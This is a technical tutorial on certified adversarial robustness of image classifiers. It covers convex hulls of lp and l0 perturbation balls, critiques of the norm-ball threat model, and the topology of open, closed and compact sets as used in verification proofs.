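Croce and Hein prove the formula by working out the faces of the hull, but it also follows from the distance to a hyperplane. For an affine margin with weights w, scaled to equal 1 at the input, the l1 distance from the input to the hyperplane where the margin is zero is 1 divided by the largest absolute weight. The l1 guarantee therefore means that no weight exceeds 1/ε₁ in absolute value. Similarly, the infinity-norm guarantee means that the absolute weights add up to at most 1/ε∞. The lp distance is 1/‖w‖_q, so it is smallest for the w with the largest lq norm within these two limits. That vector has as many weights as possible equal to 1/ε₁, one more weight with whatever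 remains of the total, and zeros elsewhere. Its lq norm gives the formula.

In the MNIST example, no weight can exceed 1 and their total cannot exceed 10. The worst case has ten weights of 1, which gives an l2 norm of √10. The best attack on these weights changes each of the ten pixels by 0.1. This change has an l1 norm of 1 and an infinity norm of 0.1, so it lies on the surface of both balls.

When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the l2 radius for the hull is √(ε₁ε∞), and otherwise it is slightly larger. This radius does not depend on the dimension d, whereas the radius for the union shrinks as d grows. The ratio of the hull's radius to the union's is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ is about √d, where it reaches about 3.8 for d = 784 and 5.3 for d = 3072.

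### Why the hull needs an affine classifier

Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the two balls. For an affine classifier, the predicted class's score minus any other score is an affine function, so its value at such an average is the same weighted average of its values at those points. If all of these values are positive, so is their average. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses the same reasoning to prove that an attacker who may mix an lp change with an lq change, in proportions that add up to one, gains nothing against a linear classifier.

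This argument fails for a general classifier, because the margin can be positive at two points and negative between them. The nearest point outside the two MNIST balls is at l2 distance 0.105, and just beyond it such a classifier may predict another class without violating either guarantee. Without further information, one can therefore prove only the radius for the union.

ReLU networks fall between these cases, because their ReLUs divide the input space into convex pieces and the network is affine on each piece. A piece that contains both balls also contains their hull. Croce and Hein use this to prove a bound for networks. The affine formulas that hold at the input define hyperplanes on which a ReLU switches or another class's score equals that of the predicted class. Let ρ₁ and ρ∞ be the smallest l1 and infinity-norm distances from the input to any of these hyperplanes. If the input is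 correctly classified, its lp robustness radius is at least the value of the hull formula with ρ₁ and ρ∞ in place of ε₁ and ε∞.

This condition is much stricter than having two certificates. A verifier can certify a ball in which many ReLUs switch, as long as the prediction stays the same, but the bound depends only on the distance to the first switch. Croce and Hein therefore developed a training method, MMR-Universal, that pushes all these hyperplanes away from the training images in both norms. They then used existing verifiers to check the l1, l2 and infinity-norm balls separately. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, they certified all three balls for 35.4% of the test images they checked. None of the ten other training methods they compared reached more than 2%. However, MMR-Universal reduced accuracy on unmodified images to 53%, compared with 77% for ordinary training.

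Croce and Hein (2021) later conjectured, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, that the result for the hull holds approximately for networks in general. For CIFAR-10 with ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the l2 radius is about 0.218 for the union and 0.614 for the hull. The usual l2 radius of 0.5 lies between them, so if the conjecture is right, training against l1 and infinity-norm attacks should be enough to resist l2 attacks as well.

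To test this, they took a network already trained against infinity-norm attacks and trained it for three more passes through the data, using only l1 and infinity-norm attacks. Its accuracy under l2 attacks rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, and under l1 attacks from 7.7% to 48.7%. A method that also used l2 attacks in training reached 67.0% under l2 attacks and took almost three times as long. These results fit the conjecture, but accuracy under attack does not certify any l2 ball.

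### The l0 ball and its convex hull

An l0 "norm" budget of t allows an attacker to change at most t entries, by any amount that keeps them in the permitted range. In three dimensions, the l0 ball consists of three line segments that cross at the original input when t = 1, and three pieces of plane when t = 2. In general, it is a union of flats (points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), with one t-dimensional flat for each choice of t entries, all cut off at the limits of the permitted range. An image with 784 pixels has about 80 million such flats for t = 3. Unlike the other balls, this union has zero volume when t is less than d. It is also not convex. For t = 1, for example, the midpoint between a change to one pixel and a change to another is a change to both, which exceeds the budget.

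This is a problem for verifiers that rely on linear bounds. They bound each unit's value from above and below by linear functions of the input, then find the extreme values of these functions over the input set. A linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on its convex hull, so these verifiers in effect work with the hull.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) worked out this hull in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks*. The simplest case is an input in the middle of its range, such as the origin when every entry must stay between −1 and 1. The hull is then the part of the l1 ball of radius t that lies inside the range. For t = 2 in three dimensions, this is a cube with its eight corners cut off.

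For an input elsewhere in the range, each change counts as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If a pixel has the value 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowering it to 0.6 is a quarter of the largest possible decrease (0.2/0.8), and raising it to 0.9 is half of the largest possible increase (0.1/0.2). The hull consists of all inputs within the range for which these fractions add up to at most t. If the attacker may change all three colour values of a pixel, only the largest of the three fractions counts towards the sum.

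Every input in the l0 ball meets the description, because it has at most t changed entries and each uses a fraction of at most 1. The described set is convex, so it contains the whole hull. For the other direction, the set is also closed and bounded, so it is the convex hull of its extreme points, which are the points that do not lie in the middle of any segment within the set. An extreme point cannot have two partly changed entries, because a little of the budget could then move from either entry to the other. It cannot have just one either, because t is a whole number, so the fractions would add up to less than t and the entry could move both ways. Every fraction at an extreme point is therefore 0 or 1, so at most t entries have changed and the point belongs to the l0 ball.

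The limits of the range matter in this description, even though removing them adds little volume. Without them, the condition on the fractions defines a stretched l1 ball. For 20 pixels and t = 2, its volume exceeds that of the hull by about 0.002%, whereas the full range has more than a trillion times the volume of the hull. The ball's small excess is again in the tips, where linear functions take their extreme values.

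Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with t = 2 and the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where each entry can range from −1 to 1. The function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 at this input. Changing only the first entry can lower it by at most 1.4, only the second by at most 3, and only the third by at most 11.55.

| Set | How far the function can fall | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hull of the l0 ball | the two largest decreases, 11.55 + 3 | −10.6 |
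| Full range | all three decreases | −12 |
| Stretched l1 ball | twice the largest decrease, 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The stretched l1 ball gives the worst of the three bounds because the function reaches its minimum over that ball at a tip where the third entry is −2.65, far outside the permitted range. In the small network that contains this function, only the bounds over the hull were tight enough to prove the required property.

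Even with the exact hull, linear bounds alone can fail to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried them on the first 100 test images of each dataset with t = 1, where the attacker may change any one pixel. The bounds proved 94 of the 97 robust cases for one MNIST network, but none of the 94 for another and none of the 61 on CIFAR-10.

The bounds are more useful inside a complete verifier. CoVerD, the fastest such verifier for l0 balls, chooses groups of pixels so that every set of t pixels lies within at least one group. For each group, it then tries to prove that the prediction stays constant when all of the group's pixels vary freely, and splits the group if the proof fails. With the new bounds, it only has to check changes to t pixels at a time within each group, so it can handle larger groups and needs fewer of them. On CoVerD's hardest robustness benchmarks, this made verification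 between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Some runs became slower, but only where both versions finished within minutes.

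## The norm ball as a model of the attacker

A proof about a norm ball protects a classifier only against attackers who stay inside that ball. The usual threat model assumes that they do. It combines four premises:

- The attacker starts from an existing input x and adds a vector of changes δ to it.
- A single number ε limits the size of δ in a fixed norm.
- The attacker can make every change within this limit, however unnatural the result looks.
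- No change within the limit alters the true label of x.

The norm-ball model assumes that perturbations inside the ball don't change the input's true label. Without this assumption, a changed prediction could be correct. If the attacker turned a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, a classifier that switched from "3" to "5" would be right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), then look for cases where it fails.

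A threat model can also describe what the attacker knows. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks attackers from those who have the training data and the network's weights down to those who have only a collection of inputs and outputs. Certificates make this ranking unnecessary because they hold regardless of what the attacker knows.

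### How the norms became standard

The first work on adversarial images, by Szegedy and colleagues, measured changes to an image with the l2 norm. They searched for the smallest change that made the network assign a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They were testing whether networks behave smoothly near their training images, and they assumed that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows.

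Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for the infinity norm on the limited precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel value changes by less than that. This argument covers only radii below one brightness step. Their radius of 0.25 for handwritten digits is about 64 steps, which they justified by noting that nearly all pixels in these images are either "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits.

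Papernot and colleagues instead limited the number of changed entries, which is the l0 "norm". Their attack made the network classify a digit as any chosen wrong class 97% of the time, changing an average of 4% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three measures against defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded every time. They declined to say which measure was best and wrote that none matches human perception perfectly. They chose these three because earlier papers had used them and because the defence's supporters had claimed security under two of them.

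Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then made the ball part of the training objective:

min over θ of the average of max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the training loss, and S is the set of allowed changes, which they took to be an infinity-norm ball. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network. They could only approximate this maximum with projected gradient descent, so their accuracies under their strongest attacks, 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, are not certificates.

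### The usual radii in pixel values

The table converts common radii into brightness steps of 1/255. The last column shows how far each entry can move if all entries move equally.

| Ball | Most that one entry can change | All entries together |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, infinity norm, 0.3 | 76.5 steps | 76.5 steps |
| MNIST, infinity norm, 0.4 | 102 steps | 102 steps |
| MNIST, l2, 2 | 255 steps | 18.2 steps |
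| CIFAR-10, infinity norm, 2/255 | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| CIFAR-10, infinity norm, 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 127.5 steps | 2.3 steps |
| CIFAR-10, l1, 12 | 255 steps | 1.0 step |

The attacker can turn four MNIST pixels from black to white with the l2 budget of 2, and can change twelve entries of a CIFAR-10 image from the minimum value to the maximum with the l1 budget of 12.

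The MNIST radii are so large because the digits are nearly black and white, but the radii cannot grow much further. At an infinity-norm radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The balls around a 3 and a 5 then both contain that grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels.

### The valid range and the scale of the inputs

Image entries must lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use only the part of the ball inside the box [0,1]^d. For the infinity norm, this part is still a box, where entry i ranges from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). A completely black pixel can only get brighter, so its interval has length ε instead of 2ε.

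With the l1 and l2 norms, the limits can also change which attack is smallest. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.8 and 0.5, and the margin is 1. Raising the first pixel lowers the margin by 4 per unit, and raising the second lowers it by 2 per unit. Without the limits, the smallest l1 attack raises the first pixel by 0.25, to 1.05, which is above the maximum of 1. With the limits, that pixel can rise by only 0.2, which lowers the margin by 0.8. The attacker must then raise the second pixel by 0.1, so the l1 distance to a zero margin is 0.3 instead of 0.25.

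A certificate for the whole norm ball is still valid when the attacker must also keep every pixel within its allowed range. But a verifier that leaves out this constraint may fail to certify a radius at which no valid image changes the prediction.

Many networks also rescale their inputs, typically by subtracting a constant from each colour channel and dividing by another. The subtraction only moves the ball, but the division can change its shape. If the divisors are 0.25 for red and green and 0.20 for blue, a cube of radius 8/255 in pixel values becomes a box that extends 0.125 from its centre in the red and green directions and 0.157 in the blue ones. The same divisors turn an l2 ball into an ellipsoid.

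Conversely, if a verifier works with the rescaled inputs and certifies an l2 ball of radius 1, the certified set in pixel values is an ellipsoid that extends 0.25 in the red and green directions and 0.20 in the blue ones. The largest l2 ball of pixel values inside it has radius 0.20.

A radius is hard to interpret without its scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, which was one brightness step on that network's input scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is 0.004. Their radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

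Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by reporting every distance on the scale from 0 to 1. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for attacks, divides each entry by the width of its permitted range. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) multiplies its infinity-norm radii by 255 to give them in brightness steps. Averages also cause confusion. The 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues reported for MNIST is a root mean square over 784 pixels, which corresponds to an l2 norm of 0.058 × 28 ≈ 1.6.

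### Slight changes that leave the ball

Shifting an image by one pixel hardly alters what people see, but it can be a large change in every lp norm. If a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels high and two pixels wide, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black and 20 others turn white. The infinity norm of the change is 1, the l2 norm is √40 ≈ 6.3 and the l1 norm is 40. The first two are more than three times the respective MNIST radii of 0.3 and 2.

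Small rotations have the same effect, and Cullen and colleagues list both kinds of change among the attacks that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover. The online guide *Beyond ℓp* adds changes in lighting, weather and viewpoint, as well as printed patches and stickers on stop signs. A sticker makes large changes to a small number of pixels. The ball also includes changes that such an attacker cannot make, because they cannot set every pixel of the camera's image independently and have to cope with shadows, viewing angles and printer limits.

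Conversely, changes of equal size can look very different. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with two changes of l2 norm 19: one replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that people cannot see. A classifier whose prediction stays the same under every change of this size gets the pineapple wrong, but if its prediction changes under some of them, it may also change under the noise.

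Choosing a better distance does not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

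If a distance is not aligned, no radius can be ideal. Suppose the nearest neighbour of an input x from another class is at distance ε*, and some inputs of x's own class are further away. A classifier that is robust only up to ε* may misclassify those inputs, while one whose prediction stays constant well beyond ε* misclassifies the neighbour.

### Label changes inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to test the premise about labels. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the infinity-norm limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

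| Radius | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images for this radius, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the network keeps its prediction, as the certificate guarantees, even when an image has changed enough that people label it differently.

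A classifier can get such a certificate by first rounding every pixel to black or white. A change of at most 0.4 never moves a fully black or fully white pixel past the midpoint, so rounding restores the original digit, even if people see a different digit in the grey pixels.

Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the images with changed labels at radius 0.3, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for this radius agreed on none. There were at most a few dozen such images, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

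For natural images, the evidence at the usual radii is weaker. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network had misclassified. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because fewer than two of the four raters had given the original label and no person had given it with high confidence. They estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming people would correctly label every image the network did.

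However, most of the invalid images did not acquire a clear new label. On about 280 of them (39%), most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest were ambiguous, so it is hard to call a constant prediction on them wrong. The 280 images are less than 3% of the test set, and the raters were a few members of the team. Certificates at this radius are also far from being limited by this problem, since the best certified accuracy in the earlier comparison of training methods was only 35.6%.

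The premise fails more clearly at larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. Some researchers had already tried to train networks to be robust at 32/255.

### Attackers who choose their own input

The ball is centred on an input that the attacker did not choose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers face this restriction. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

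- an indistinguishable change to a given input;
- any change to a given input that preserves its content;
- any input that does not look suspicious;
- any input with a required content, such as a working piece of malware;
- any input at all.

A small norm ball approximates only attacks in which the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade automatic copyright detection. Viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with obvious changes, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and both changes fall outside a small ball.

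An attacker who can choose the input may not need to change it. The AD-CERT network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 misclassifies about a fifth of unmodified CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image therefore has about a 69% chance of finding one among five random images.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defences study toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. They exempt work that uses a real application to justify its limits on the attacker, including a spam-filter study that limited how many features the attacker could change. They also accept that small input changes can be worth studying for reasons other than security.

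### Certificates for attacked inputs

A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct, so even an attacker who makes only small changes in the norm the certificate uses can end up with a certified input, as Cullen and colleagues stress. Suppose an input has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attack first changes its prediction at distance 0.9. The attacker can continue to distance 1.2, where the network may predict the wrong class with a certified radius of 0.2. The defender receives only the altered input, and the network's prediction for it has a valid certificate.

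The certificate would still help if the defender knew that no attacker could move an input by more than 0.2. Distance is symmetric, so the original image would lie in the certified ball around the altered one, and the network would give both the same prediction. In the example, the attacker moved the image by 1.2, so this reasoning does not apply. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates work against attackers with a known bound, but such a bound is rarely known for deployed systems.

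They also object that published radii help attackers, who can skip the certified ball and search only outside it, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They further argue that a radius means little on its own, because a certificate of radius 2 looks the same whether all other images in the dataset lie within an l2 distance of 2 from the given image or none do.

Cullen and colleagues worry mainly about how people interpret the word "guarantee". Users who believe that a certified model is secure may neglect other protections, which they call security theatre. They agree that even partial protection improves security, but think that the false confidence may outweigh the gain. They argue for this claim about how people behave but don't measure it.

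### The case for the norm ball

Norm balls give researchers a precise problem to solve. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against a well-defined class of attacks because earlier defences had offered no clear guarantee. They described this robustness as a "stepping stone" and left better measures of visual similarity to later work.

Small balls also matter because most stronger attackers can make small changes too. A pirate who may crop a video may also alter its pixels imperceptibly. Robustness inside a small ball is therefore necessary for security against nearly every attacker that Gilmer and colleagues list, but it is not sufficient, since a network that has it may still be vulnerable to most of them. Training for this robustness can also make a network worse on other inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for infinity-norm radii below 0.1 did worse than ordinary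 ones on digits that people had altered enough to change the correct label.

Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for convenience and note that their theory does not require intent. A certificate covers an accidental sensor disturbance as well as an attack. They also point out that the theory does not require images or an lp norm. For text, one can certify that a prediction stays the same after a certain number of edits.

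A shared set of norms and radii also makes results comparable, which was why Carlini and Wagner kept them. But researchers may then certify robustness in the norm for which they have a method, even when the attacker's budget is in another. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proves l2 certificates and lists other norms and changes of meaning as open problems. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the l2 norm for certificates but the infinity norm for attack budgets, and calls this mismatch its most important limitation. On one dataset, a detector based on the language model LLaMA3-8B was correct and certified on 76.2% of samples at an l2 radius of 0.05, and on 69.4% at 0.187, the radius that the paper uses to cover the infinity-norm budget.

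## Open, closed and compact sets, shown on norm balls

The usual threat model allows every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, including changes of size exactly ε. Replacing ≤ with < would remove only the surface of the ball. This matters in proofs because a classifier's margin always has a smallest value on the full ball, but may not have one once the surface is removed.

The open ball with centre x and radius r contains all points at distance less than r from x. The closed ball contains all points at distance at most r from x, and the sphere contains all points at distance exactly r.

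### Interior, boundary and closure

The definitions of interior and boundary points use balls, as in NTNU's course notes *Interior points, boundary points, open and closed sets*. A point is an interior point of a set S if some ball around it lies entirely in S. It is a boundary point if every ball around it contains both points in S and points outside S. A boundary point may or may not belong to S.

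The interior of a set S is the set of its interior points, and the closure of S is S together with all its boundary points. S is open if all its points are interior points, and closed if it contains all its boundary points. The lecture notes *Open sets and closed sets* equivalently define the interior as the largest open set inside S.

To test these definitions on the open ball, take a point y at distance s < r from the centre. If z is closer to y than r − s, the triangle inequality gives

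‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − y‖ + ‖y − x‖ < (r − s) + s = r.

The ball of radius r − s around y therefore lies inside the open ball, so y is an interior point. A point at distance exactly r is a boundary point, because an arbitrarily small step towards the centre lands inside the ball and one away from the centre lands outside. Similar reasoning gives the rest of the table.

| Set | Interior | Boundary | Closure | Type |
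|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ball | itself | sphere | closed ball | open |
| Closed ball | open ball | sphere | itself | closed |
| Sphere | empty | itself | itself | closed |

A set can also be neither open nor closed. An open ball plus a single point of its surface is not open, because the added point is not an interior point, and not closed, because the other surface points are missing. Rounding also produces such sets. If a camera rounds brightness to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, the values it records as 128 run from 127.5 to 128.5, including 127.5 but not 128.5.

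Equivalently, a set is closed if and only if every convergent sequence of its points has its limit in the set. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on all lie in the open interval (−1, 1), but their limit 1 does not, so the interval is not closed. It follows from the limit condition that the intersection of two closed sets is closed. The part of a closed ball that lies within the pixel range [0,1]^d is therefore closed.

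### Every lp norm gives the same open sets

All lp norms on R^d give the same open sets, even though these definitions rely on balls, whose shape depends on the norm. The lp norm of a vector is at least its infinity norm and at most d^(1/p) times as large, so every lp ball contains a smaller cube with the same centre, and every cube contains an lp ball with the same centre. A set therefore contains an lp ball around a point exactly when it contains a cube around that point. This means that the set has the same interior points in every lp norm, and these determine whether it is open.

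Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other (Johnson, 2012, *Notes on the equivalence of norms*). Such norms also have the same closed and compact sets (lecture notes, *normed vector spaces*). The choice of p therefore changes the numbers in a guarantee, such as the factor of 55.4 between l2 and infinity-norm radii on CIFAR-10, but not whether a set is open, closed or compact.

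The l0 "norm", which counts changed entries, gives different open and closed sets. Two different inputs differ in at least one entry, so the open l0 ball of radius 1 around x contains only x. Under this distance, every point of every set is therefore an interior point, and every set is both open and closed.

The agreement between the lp norms also requires a fixed number of entries, as Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) note in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. A vector with n entries equal to 1/n has l1 norm 1 and infinity norm 1/n, so as n grows, these vectors approach zero in the infinity norm but stay at distance 1 from it in the l1 norm.

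### Compact sets and worst perturbations

A set is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The open interval (−1, 1) is not compact, because every subsequence of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converges to 1, which lies outside the interval. The real line is not compact either, because 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

By the Heine-Borel theorem, a subset of R^d is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded, where bounded means that it fits inside some ball. To show that a closed and bounded set is compact, we take any sequence in the set, enclose the set in a cube, and cut the cube into 2^d cubes with half the side length. At least one of these contains infinitely many terms of the sequence, so we cut that one in the same way. Repeating this gives nested cubes whose side lengths shrink to zero. We then pick a term from each cube, each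 later in the sequence than the one before. These terms form a convergent subsequence, and its limit belongs to the set because the set is closed.

Every closed lp ball in R^d is therefore compact, and so is its intersection with the pixel range. The l0 ball restricted to that range is also compact, because it is a finite union of closed and bounded sets.

By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains a smallest and a largest value. To prove this for the smallest value, we choose a sequence of points in the set at which the function approaches its infimum, the greatest lower bound of its values. Some subsequence converges to a point x* in the set, and by continuity the value at x* equals the infimum.

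In verification, the relevant function is the margin m of c, the class predicted at the centre of the ball. The margin is continuous because the class scores are, so every closed ball contains a worst perturbation, an input x* at which the margin is smallest. If the margin at x* is not positive, some other class scores at least as high as c there, and a verifier can exhibit x* to disprove the claim that the margin is positive throughout the ball.

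An open ball may contain no worst perturbation. Consider a classifier with one input x and margin 1 − x. The open ball of radius 1 around 0 is the interval (−1, 1), and the margin is positive everywhere in it. The infimum of the margin is 0, but no point attains it, because an attacker can always lower the margin by moving closer to 1. The prediction is constant on the interval, but a verifier that requires a positive lower bound on the margin cannot certify it, because no such bound exists. On the closed interval [−1, 1], the margin attains its minimum of 0 at x = 1, where the two classes tie.

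If a verifier proves a lower bound μ > 0 on the margin over an open ball, the same bound holds on the closed ball. Every point of the surface is a limit of points inside, so by continuity the margin there is also at least μ. A method that proves positive lower bounds therefore can't certify more balls by leaving out the surface.

### Enlarging a certified ball

If the margin is positive everywhere on a closed ball, it is also positive slightly beyond the ball's surface. The set of all inputs with a positive margin is open, because a continuous function that is positive at a point is also positive near it. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) proves that whenever a compact set lies inside an open set, so do all points within some distance δ > 0 of the compact set. The paper studies which starting states of a system lead safely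 to a target despite disturbances, but its proof works for any norm and applies directly to certified balls.

The proof uses another property of compact sets: if a collection of open sets covers a compact set, finitely many of them already cover it.

1. Each point y of the closed ball has a radius δ_y > 0 such that the ball of radius δ_y around y lies in U.
2. The open balls with half these radii cover the closed ball, so finitely many of them cover it.
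3. Let δ be the smallest of these finitely many half-radii.
4. Any point within δ of the closed ball is within δ of some point in it, which in turn is within δ_y/2 of one of the chosen centres y. The triangle inequality puts the first point within δ + δ_y/2 ≤ δ_y of y, and hence in U.

Step 3 requires finitely many balls, because infinitely many positive radii can come arbitrarily close to zero. This happens for the margin 1 − x on the open interval (−1, 1). The largest radius at y is 1 − y, which shrinks to zero as y approaches 1. The margin is not positive throughout any larger interval centered at 0.

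The proof does not say how large δ is. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change, supplies a number. Suppose that the margin is at least μ > 0 on the closed ball of radius r, and that

|m(y) − m(z)| ≤ L ‖y − z‖

for all y and z in a larger ball that contains the proposed enlargement. A point at distance r + t from the centre is at distance t from the closed ball, so its margin is at least μ − Lt. This is positive when t < μ/L. The radius can therefore grow by any amount below μ/L.

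For the margin 1 − 3x_1 − 4x_2 from the earlier worked example, L is the dual norm of the weights. Starting from balls of radius 0.1 around the origin gives:

| Norm | L | Minimum margin μ | μ/L | 0.1 + μ/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| infinity norm | 7 | 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.143 |

The last column equals the exact distance to a zero margin in each norm, so a region grown by the full μ/L would reach a point where the margin is zero. For a neural network, μ/L is usually smaller than the possible growth, because the margin rarely falls at the maximum rate over the whole distance.

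The bound remains valid if μ is too low or L too high, but not if L is too low. Zhou and colleagues compared CLEVER, which estimates Lipschitz constants statistically, with their own method, which computes guaranteed bounds. On small networks, CLEVER's estimates were almost always slightly too low, by about 1% on average, so a radius based on them could be slightly too large. In one case CLEVER's estimate was far too high, at about 127 when the true value was about 2.45.

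### Infinitely many dimensions

The Heine-Borel theorem fails for inputs with infinitely many entries. The sequence space l2 consists of all infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. Let e_n be the sequence with 1 in place n and 0 elsewhere. Every e_n has length 1, so it lies in the closed unit ball, and any two of them are √2 apart. The terms of a convergent sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, so no subsequence of the e_n converges. The closed unit ball is therefore closed and bounded but not compact. The same argument applies in the other lp norms, where any two different e_n are 2^(1/p) apart, or 1 apart in the infinity norm.

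Without compactness, there may be no worst perturbation even on a closed ball. Take sequences with a finite l1 norm and the margin

m(x) = 1 − (½x_2 + ⅔x_3 + ¾x_4 + …),

in which entry n has the weight 1 − 1/n. An l1 attacker would put the whole budget into the entry with the largest weight, but here each weight is smaller than the next. Raising entry n by 1 reduces the margin to 1/n, so the infimum on the closed unit ball is 0. No point attains it, because every weight is below 1. The enlargement argument fails too. The margin is positive on the whole closed ball, but an attacker with a budget even slightly above 1 can make it negative by choosing a late enough entry.

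Images have finitely many entries, so image classifiers avoid this problem. Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, address it for systems whose states are infinite sequences or functions. They embed the space in a larger, compact one, but prove that no such embedding preserves all distances when the space is the closed unit ball of an infinite-dimensional lp space.

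An earlier construction made the unit vectors e_n converge to the centre of the ball, although they all lie on its surface. Bennett and Farjudian instead represent each point z by the function y ↦ ‖y − z‖ − ‖z‖. In l2, the functions for e_n tend to √(‖y‖² + 1) − 1, while the function for the centre is ‖y‖, so the limit differs from the centre.

### Imprecise measurements and closed sets

Zhou and colleagues also give a physical reason for working with closed sets. Suppose an instrument measures inputs from a set S with an error smaller than δ. The possible readings are all points at distance less than δ from some point of S. Replacing S by its closure adds no readings. If a reading y is at distance s < δ from a boundary point z, then S contains a point less than δ − s from z. This point is less than δ from y, so it could have produced the same reading. For example, when δ = 0.01, the intervals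 (−1, 1) and [−1, 1] both give readings between −1.01 and 1.01, so we cannot tell from a reading whether the input came from the open interval or its closure.

The closure is also the largest set with this property, because any point outside it is a positive distance from S, which a precise enough instrument would detect. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyse only closed sets of inputs. Since they assume all inputs lie in a bounded box, these sets are compact.

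They take this argument from earlier work on computer-controlled physical systems. Moggi, Farjudian and Taha (2019), in *System Analysis and Robustness*, point out that computers add a second source of imprecision, because they cannot represent most real numbers exactly. Ignoring limit points can also make a safety analysis wrong. Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017), in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce. In their model, the ball comes to rest in finite time, but only after infinitely many bounces. An analysis that includes every state the ball can reach in finitely many bounces still misses the state of rest, which is a limit of those states.

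When there is imprecision, a yes-or-no answer about a closed set is reliable only if it stays the same when the set grows by a small enough amount. The answer to "Is the margin positive everywhere in this set?" meets this condition for every compact set. A "yes" stays the same by the enlargement argument, and a "no" stays the same because the larger set still contains a point where the margin is not positive.

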